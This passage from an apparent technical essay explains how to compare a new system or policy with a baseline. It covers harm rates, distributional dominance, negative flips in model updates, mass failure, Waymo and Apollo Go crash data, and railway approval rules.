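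Scauda and colleagues also reanalysed data on 987 patients from I-SPY2, a trial of drugs taken before breast cancer surgery. Success meant a complete response, with no invasive cancer left in the tissue that surgeons removed. Among patients with triple-negative cancer, 19% of those on the control treatment had a complete response, compared with 66% of those on pembrolizumab. If these rates are right, switching the control patients to pembrolizumab would raise their complete response rate by 47 percentage points, and at most 19% of them could lose a complete response they would otherwise have had. For patients on veliparib and carboplatin, 56% of whom had a complete response, switching to pembrolizumab would raise the rate by only 9 points, and up to 34% of them could lose a complete response.

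Ranking the moves by average gain put one group, the triple-negative patients on the control treatment, in the top tier. The priority score put three groups there, all on the control treatment. The ranking is uncertain because many groups are small. In simulated trials of the same size, only about half of the groups that belonged in the top three or top six were ranked there. Scauda and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration rather than clinical advice, partly because the trial changed patients' chances of getting each drug as results came in.

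A harm budget limits total harm but not who bears it, so all of the losses could fall on one subgroup. Jin and Egami's method can apply the budget to each subgroup separately, though each calculation then uses data from fewer trial participants.

### A penalty at every step

When a policy makes a series of decisions, each one also affects the situations that come later. Li and colleagues handle this by subtracting a penalty for harm at every step:

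adjusted reward = outcome − β × harm rate

The harm rate here is the estimated share of patients in the same state who would do worse with the chosen action than with a reference action. A larger β means giving up more of the outcome to avoid harm. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest total adjusted reward.

In their example of four patients who can each have surgery twice, the second operation adds an average of 0.25 points per patient but harms half of them, so the algorithm drops it if β is greater than 0.5. Unlike a cap, a given β doesn't guarantee a particular harm rate, so the designer may have to try several values to reach a target.

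The method also requires us to assume a correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two actions, and this assumption can change the decision. In the earlier bell-curve example, the average outcome rises by 0.5. With β set to 2, assuming a correlation of 0 gives a penalty of 0.72, so the change isn't worth making. Assuming a correlation of 0.9 gives a penalty of only 0.26, so it is. Jin and Egami's method avoids this assumption by guarding against the worst possible pairing of outcomes, so it may withhold treatments that would have harmed hardly anyone.

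Li and colleagues tested their method on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each with 60 months of records. With an assumed correlation of 0, a policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and an estimated harm rate of 26.8%. Setting β to 3 lowered these to 5.32 and 12.2%, and setting it to 7 lowered them to 5.10 and 6.5%. The reductions were similar with assumed correlations of 0.5 and 1. But they report the same 26.8% harm rate for the first policy at all three correlations, although their formula makes the harm rate depend on the correlation. The results therefore don't show how much the true reduction in harm depends on the assumed correlation.

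### Decision aids that remove the right answer

A decision aid can lead someone to make a mistake they would not have made alone. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study aids in which a classifier picks out the most likely labels for an image, called a prediction set, and a person must choose one of them. This can help by removing wrong answers, but if the set leaves out the right label, the person can't choose it.

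To estimate the harm rate, Straitouri and colleagues assume that removing wrong labels from the set never makes a person miss a right answer they would otherwise have chosen. The aid then harms a case exactly when the person would be right alone and the set leaves out the right label. Researchers can count these cases by having people label images on their own before anyone uses the aid.

No experiment can check this assumption for an individual. A weaker assumption, that removing wrong labels doesn't lower people's average success rate on any image, can be tested, but it gives only a range for the harm rate. The lower end is the share of cases in which the person is right without help and the set leaves out the right label. The upper end adds the share in which the person is wrong without help and the set includes the right label. For images that people label correctly 77% of the time, that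 added share could be as high as 23%, which would make the range too wide to be much use. Straitouri and colleagues found that the range was often wide.

The designer controls the harm by making the sets longer or shorter. A set with every label in it does no harm and gives no help. Under the stronger assumption, the expected harm rate stays below a limit α if the designer chooses the shortest sets for which

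(n × observed harm rate + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of human answers in the calibration data.

Straitouri and colleagues tested this on noisy photographs with 16 possible labels, using five classifiers. Any shortening of the list caused some harm. A 1% limit on harm ruled out the settings that gave people the highest accuracy. The same trade-off appeared in 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who had used prediction sets. An aid that let people choose labels outside the set wouldn't force these errors, but its benefit would depend on whether people knew when to overrule it.

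### Using the old version

AI developers have an advantage over doctors because they can keep using the old version after an update, for example to help train the new one. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers that have to learn new categories, which tends to make them worse at the old ones. During training, the method adds a bonus to the scores of the new categories, so the old categories have to score higher by a wider margin. They keep some of that margin when the bonus is removed. The new model also learns from the correct predictions of the old model and of a second new model trained in the ordinary way.

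On the ImageNet benchmark, the ordinary update had negative flips on 9.2% of test images from the old categories, compared with 6.1% for Ricci and colleagues' method. The overall error rates were almost the same, at 32.9% and 32.8%, so reducing case-by-case losses doesn't always mean accepting a worse average. The method's main drawback was that it required training an extra model.

Another option is to send risky inputs back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of inputs in three model updates, choosing the inputs by either the new model's confidence in its answer or a signal that compared the two models. On mathematics problems, confidence caught 40% of one update's negative flips and the comparison caught 27%. On two sets of programming problems, the comparison caught 31% and 29% of the flips, while confidence caught 15% and 0%.

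Sending an input back to the old model helps only if the old model is right and the new one is wrong. In the reverse case, it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Only one of the three cases had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of the 164 programming problems in the benchmark. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, which a developer wouldn't have in advance. A signal that compares the models requires running both on every input.

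Developers can also mix the results of the two versions. Irankhah and Arif did this for search by combining the rankings of the old retriever, BM25, and its replacement. Each passage gets 1/(60 + its rank) points from each retriever that lists it, and the ten passages with the most points form the new list. A passage that both retrievers rank tenth gets 2/70, or 0.029 points, while one that only the new retriever finds gets at most 1/61, or 0.016. The method therefore favours passages that both retrievers list and can leave out the best passages that only the new one finds.

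On Natural Questions, replacing BM25 with BGE broke 97 queries that had worked before. Mixing the two rankings cut this to 23, but it also reduced the net gain over BM25 from 1,177 queries to 873. Mixing prevented 74 failures but missed 378 queries that BGE alone would have fixed, or about five for each failure prevented. With E5 in place of BGE, mixing prevented 51 failures and missed 413 fixes, or about eight for each failure prevented.

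On HotpotQA, however, mixing the rankings this way reduced the number of broken queries and increased the net gain for both BGE and E5. Alternating passages from the two lists did the same for all three replacements. One possible reason is that BM25 already succeeded on 88% of HotpotQA queries, compared with 46% on Natural Questions, so its ranking deserved more weight. On the financial questions, where BM25 succeeded on 47%, mixing again reduced both the number of broken queries and the net gain.

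Keeping both lists in full guarantees that no query loses a relevant passage that BM25 found. The language model that writes the answer may then have to read up to 20 passages instead of ten. The guarantee also covers only the search step, since the extra passages could lead the model to a wrong answer.

Finally, a developer can let users keep the old version. If each of the ten users in the earlier example could choose, user 1 would switch to the new policy and the other nine would stay with the baseline. The average score would be 6.45, compared with 6 if everyone switched, and nobody would lose. This wouldn't work if user 1's gain depended on the others' losses, for example because the new policy took points from them to give to user 1.

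Users also have to know which version is better for them. In the earlier drug example, letting patients choose saved more of them than giving everyone the drug, but only because the patients chose well. Chatbot users can easily tell which version's tone they prefer, but they may not notice that the version they prefer gives worse medical advice. The developer must also keep the old version running, with any safety flaws that the update fixed.

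## Which safety claims need which comparison

A developer who retires an old version usually wants to tell users that the new one is safer, which can mean at least seven different things. Some of these claims can be checked by comparing the two outcome distributions, while others require knowing how the same case would have gone under each policy. A claim about mass failure also requires knowing how many cases fail at the same time.

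In these claims, "harm" usually has its everyday meaning of an injury, a loss or a dangerous answer, regardless of what would have happened under the baseline. We can call this "damage" to avoid confusing it with the harm rate. A case's outcome is then the negative of its damage, so a higher outcome is still better.

### Less damage on average, and severe damage no more often

"The new policy does less harm on average" means E[Y] > E[X]. A comparison of means supports this claim, but a count of incidents doesn't. Suppose among 1,000 users the baseline causes ten incidents with 1 point of damage each, and the new policy causes five with 3 points each. The number of incidents halves, but the total damage rises from 10 points to 15.

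"Severe harm is no more frequent" is a claim about a single threshold. If damage counts as severe when the outcome is s or lower, the claim is

P(Y ≤ s) ≤ P(X ≤ s)

A new policy can lower average damage and still make severe damage more common. Suppose the baseline does 1 point of damage to each of 1,000 users, while the new policy does none to 990 of them and 50 points to each of the other ten. Average damage falls from 1 point to 0.5, but ten users now suffer severe damage and none did before. If people disagree about where "severe" begins, the claim that severe damage is no more common than under the baseline has to hold at every threshold they might pick. If they might pick any threshold, the claim becomes distributional dominance.

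Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes figures relevant to both claims. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages.

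| Worst injury in the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury, including death | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

If each mile is a case and the worst injury is its outcome, Waymo's distribution is better at both thresholds. Average damage is therefore also lower, however many minor injuries we count as equal to a serious one. But this comparison treats a death as equivalent to a serious injury. Waymo combines them partly because a technology that turned serious injuries into deaths would otherwise look safer than it was. Waymo has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so we don't know whether dominance would hold if death were a separate level.

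When comparing its cars with human drivers, Waymo counts every injury crash in which its cars hit something or are hit, regardless of fault, and gives more weight to human crash rates in the areas where it drives most. It also raises the human injury-crash rate because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that increase, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

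A fair comparison also uses the same unit for both crash rates. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make its cars look much worse than they are.

A lower rate per mile doesn't guarantee fewer injuries in total either, since driverless taxis may lead people to travel more. Waymo replies that overall driving would have to rise by more than 80% for crashes to increase. But the break-even point depends on how many of the taxis' miles replace human driving. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, the taxis increase the total number of injury crashes if less than 18% of their miles replace human driving.

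### A floor that is never crossed

"No outcome ever falls below c" means P(Y ≥ c) = 1. A comparison with the baseline can support this only if the baseline itself never falls below c. In that case, dominance carries the floor over to the new policy:

P(Y ≥ c) ≥ P(X ≥ c) = 1

The inequality is the definition of dominance applied at the threshold c. Since no probability exceeds 1, P(Y ≥ c) must equal 1. The proof uses only this threshold, so the floor still holds even if the new policy does worse at every threshold above c.

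A new policy can have a higher mean than the baseline and a low harm rate, but still fall below a floor that the baseline meets. Suppose the baseline always scores 5, and the new policy scores 10 in 99% of cases and 0 in the rest. The mean rises to 9.9 and the harm rate is only 1%, but the new policy sometimes falls below a floor of 5.

Approximate dominance, as in the relaxed training constraint that Chittepu and colleagues used, is not enough either. If the new policy falls short of dominance by a tenth of a percentage point and the shortfall is at c, one case in 1,000 crosses the floor. Even if none of 1,000 independent test cases crosses the floor, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A claim of "never" therefore usually needs an argument about how the system works, such as a physical limit on a motor's speed.

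The outcome distribution is enough to check a floor only if the floor is also the same for everyone. When the new policy raises user 1's score in the ten-user example, the lowest score rises from 1 to 1.5, so nobody falls below 1. But suppose user 10 is guaranteed at least 9.8 points by contract. The baseline gives them 10, and the new policy gives them only 9.5. To check floors that differ between users, we need to know each user's score under the new policy.

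The floor must also apply to the outcome that we compared. If a delivery robot's journey times under a new policy dominate those under the baseline, no journey takes longer than the baseline's maximum, but the robot may still break a speed limit that it always kept to under the baseline.

### A thousand users failing at once

Suppose 1,000 users rely on a system every day. Under the baseline, each user has an independent 1% chance of a failure each day. Under the new policy, the system has a 0.9% chance each day of failing for all users, and otherwise works for everyone.

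| On a given day | Baseline | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular user has a failure | 1% | 0.9% |
| Average number of users with a failure | 10 | 9 |
| Chance that at least 1 user has a failure | 99.996% | 0.9% |
| Chance that at least 19 do | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Chance that at least 50 do | less than 1 in 10¹⁹ | 0.9% |
| Chance that all 1,000 do | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 0.9% |

The new policy dominates the baseline for each user separately and for all users pooled together. Its harm rate is at most 0.9%, because only users who have a failure under the new policy can do worse than under the baseline. But an event that was practically impossible under the baseline happens about three times a year under the new policy.

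"Mass failure is no more likely" is therefore a claim about the number of users, N, with a failure at the same time. If k failures count as a mass failure, we need

P(N ≥ k under the new policy) ≤ P(N ≥ k under the baseline)

The unit of comparison is now a whole day's service, not one user. In the example, the inequality holds for every k up to 18 and fails for every k from 19 to 1,000. Someone who wants as many trouble-free days as possible should prefer the new policy, but a repair team that can help 50 users a day should prefer the baseline, which will almost certainly never overwhelm it.

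This dependence among users is different from the coupling between the two policies. The coupling determines which baseline day is matched with which day under the new policy, so changing it can change the harm rate but not the number of failures on any day. Making users' failures under one policy more correlated changes the distribution of the daily number of failures, even though each user's own chance of a failure stays the same.

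Strassen's theorem guarantees that for any single user, some coupling leaves that user no worse off on any day. No coupling can do this for all 1,000 users at once. If one did, then whenever all the users had a failure under the new policy, they would all have had one under the baseline, so the baseline would also have to produce failures for all 1,000 at once at least 0.9% of the time.

Dependence among users is easier to observe than the coupling, since we can run the new policy for everyone and count the failures each day. But we may have to wait a long time for a bad day. A 100-day trial has a 40% chance of showing no failures. An evaluator who saw none and treated the results as 100,000 independent successes would conclude that the failure rate was below about 0.003%, when the true rate is 300 times that.

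Something like this happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. At least 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road in what police called a "system failure", according to Reuters. The police reported no injuries, but some passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered each car's emergency rule of stopping where it was, and reports that other vehicles ran into some of the stopped cars. Baidu had still not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

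Stopping may be a sensible rule for one car that loses its connection, but when every car follows it at once, they block the city's main roads. FintecDaily describes a similar event in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights and Waymo's cars stopped where they were.

In November 2026, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Even if he is right, a crash rate per mile doesn't measure how likely 100 cars are to stop at the same time.

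### One collision near a school

After an accident, people often want to know whether it would have happened under the baseline. To answer this question about a single case, we need to know, or model, how that case would have gone under the baseline.

Fleet statistics can't show whether a human driver would have avoided a particular crash. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths where human drivers would have had about 58. The 58 could include all three of those crashes or none of them. In general, when failures are rare and the new policy fails no more often than the baseline, the two failure rates are consistent with any chance from 0% to 100% that the baseline would have avoided a given failure of the new policy.

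On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board gives preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger and was empty. The girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, and hit her about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

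In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If so, the human-driven car would have had more than five times the kinetic energy at impact, since energy rises with the square of speed. The Robot Report points out that the 14 mph figure is hard to verify because Waymo has not released a video.

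This is the right type of evidence for a claim about a single incident, but the result depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Waymo's "same situation" appears to include the car's speed when the girl came into view. If so, the model compares how well the car and a person brake, but leaves out whether a person would have been driving more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is examining the wider question of whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026).

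A rough calculation suggests that the Waymo car would probably have stopped before reaching the girl if it had kept to the 15 mph limit it had just left and she had appeared at the same distance. With constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow from speed u to speed v is proportional to u² − v². Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. A human driver who brakes later might have needed to go slower still to stop in time.

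The human baselines also differ. The fleet statistics use average drivers, including tired, drunk and distracted ones, whereas the reconstruction uses a fully attentive driver. Waymo explains that it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. A fleet comparison with average drivers and a favourable comparison with an attentive driver in one crash therefore don't together support a general claim about either baseline.

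Reconstructions can also mislead if they start only from the baseline's failures. Waymo simulated how its system would have handled fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the system could save lives. But every case was a fatal crash under the baseline, so the study could not include crashes that the system would cause and a human would avoid. Finding those requires starting from the new policy's crashes, as in Santa Monica.

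### Every user and every existing use

The claim "No user is made worse off" requires a harm rate of zero. With a million users, a harm rate of 1% means 10,000 are worse off. Showing dominance doesn't establish the claim either, because, as we saw, a policy can dominate the baseline and still leave most users worse off.

When people use a system many times, we have to decide whether the claim covers each use or each user's average outcome. Averages are easier to check because a developer can run both versions repeatedly on a user's typical requests without pairing the runs. But the developer has to do this separately for each user.

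Waymo had fewer injury crashes of every type it lists than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but the size of the reduction varied widely. Human drivers would have had 404 crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15, or 96% fewer. They would have had 169 rear-end crashes, while Waymo had 88, or 48% fewer. Rear-end crashes made up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected with human drivers, but nearly half of Waymo's. Some of the people hurt in those 88 crashes might have been fine if a person had been driving the Waymo car. We can't tell from these statistics how many, but the number of crashes in which switching from human drivers to Waymo hurt someone can't exceed Waymo's total of about 183 injury crashes.

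"Existing uses keep working" is a narrower claim. It requires no negative flips, meaning that every use that works with the baseline also works with the new version. A developer has to test both versions on the same uses, but can ignore anything that didn't work before. A higher success rate isn't enough, because the rate can rise even when some existing uses stop working.

An update can leave users worse off without breaking any existing use, for example if answers drop from excellent to adequate. It can also leave a user better off overall while breaking a program they depend on. So the claim that existing uses keep working doesn't imply that users are no worse off overall, or vice versa.

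Many uses involve several steps, so a small rate of negative flips can do a lot of damage. Suppose a company has automated tasks that each rely on 20 correct answers, and an update breaks 2% of the answers that used to be right. If the breaks are independent, about a third of the tasks stop working (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%). If the breaks are all in the same few tasks, only about 2% stop working. The flip rate per answer is the same in both cases, so the company needs to test whole tasks.

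### What should a regulator demand?

Under a long-standing railway rule, a new system can be approved only if it is at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. The rule is known as GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). *iESM Volume 2 Issue 1.4* (2022), a handbook on railway safety, lists three ways to evaluate a risk: comparing with a reference system, meeting existing standards, and estimating the risk directly.

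GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. Suppose falls onto the track seriously injure six people a year on an existing metro line, and train doors injure two. On a new driverless line with platform barriers, falls injure one person a year and doors injure four. The new line passes because the total drops from eight to five, even though door injuries double. Some of the people caught in the doors would have travelled safely on the old line.

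Of the seven claims, GAMAB requires either less damage on average or no increase in the frequency of severe damage, depending on how the evaluator measures risk. It doesn't require any particular passenger to be at least as safe. It also doesn't automatically cover mass failure, since an evaluator who counts only total injuries would treat one disaster with 100 injuries the same as 100 accidents with one injury each.

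Other rules require more. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires the operator to keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Under ALARP, the operator of the new metro line would also have to fix its doors if the fix were cheap. *Railway applications*, a safety standard for automated urban trains, notes that countries use different principles, such as ALARP and GAME, which is closely related to GAMAB.

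China's new rules for driverless cars combine an overall comparison with specific requirements. According to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will have to match the safety of human drivers from July 2027 and build in features such as an override that switches the system off. 凤凰网科技 reports that the final draft of a mandatory national standard requires cars to handle a lost connection without remote help. This requirement targets the cause that 凤凰网科技 gives for the Wuhan stoppage, which might not show up in a comparison of crash rates.

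California's regulators have also considered more than overall crash rates. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Three of them had driven into a closed construction area six days earlier, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo had already made changes after similar incidents in May. The company replied that the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department cited "recurring incursions".

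There is a good case for approving any system with a better distribution of outcomes. At the crash rates Waymo reports, human drivers would have had about 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its cars did over the same 271 million miles. Waymo cites a model by the research organisation RAND, in which releasing driverless cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. A rule that no one may be worse off would also be impossible to satisfy, because nobody can show that each person hurt by a driverless car would have been hurt anyway. And if people can't tell in advance who will gain or lose, a lower risk at every level of severity gives each of them a reason to accept the change.

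Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks driverless cars need to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. Sataua reports that he is cautious partly because Waymo's software keeps changing, so figures that combine years of driving may not describe the cars now on the road. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also covers only surface streets, so it can't show that the cars are safer on freeways, which is where California intervened. It doesn't establish the risk of death or of many cars failing together either. The people who suffer new types of accident may not be the ones who benefit, so who should bear the harm is a separate question.

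The two sides disagree less than it seems. The case for early approval is strongest against a demand for perfection, but a regulator can require more than a better average without requiring that nobody be made worse off. When a particular failure keeps happening and the developer can fix it, the regulator can require the fix without necessarily giving up the rest of the benefit. California let Waymo's cars stay on surface streets, where the evidence for them is strong, and stopped them on freeways until the company shows that they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Keeping them off freeways may still lead to more deaths if human drivers are more dangerous there than Waymo's cars, and we can't tell from Waymo's published comparison whether they are.

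A sensible standard for public approval would therefore cover severe damage and mass failure as well as average outcomes, and would require developers to fix known, recurring faults when the cost is reasonable. It would not require proof about every case. Waymo says its crash statistics don't establish that its cars are "safe enough", and decides whether they are through a separate process before each release.

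### The seven claims compared

In the table, X is a case's outcome under the baseline policy, Y is its outcome under the new policy, and N is the number of cases that fail at the same time.

| Claim | Exact quantity | Weakest comparison that supports it | Not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less harm on average | E[Y] > E[X] | The two means | Fewer incidents |
| Severe harm no more frequent | P(Y ≤ s) ≤ P(X ≤ s) | The two distributions at the threshold s | A better mean |
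| An absolute floor never crossed | P(Y ≥ c) = 1 | The two distributions at c, if the baseline never falls below c | A better mean with a low harm rate |
| Mass failure no more likely | P(N ≥ k) no higher than under the baseline | The distributions of N at k | Dominance for every user separately |
| This incident would not have happened under the baseline | Whether X would have avoided the failure in this case | A reconstruction of the same case under the baseline | Any fleet statistics that show fewer failures |
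| No user made worse off | P(Y < X) = 0 | Each user's outcome under both policies | Dominance, or a low but positive harm rate |
| Existing uses keep working | No negative flips among current uses | Both versions tested on every use that works now | A higher success rate |
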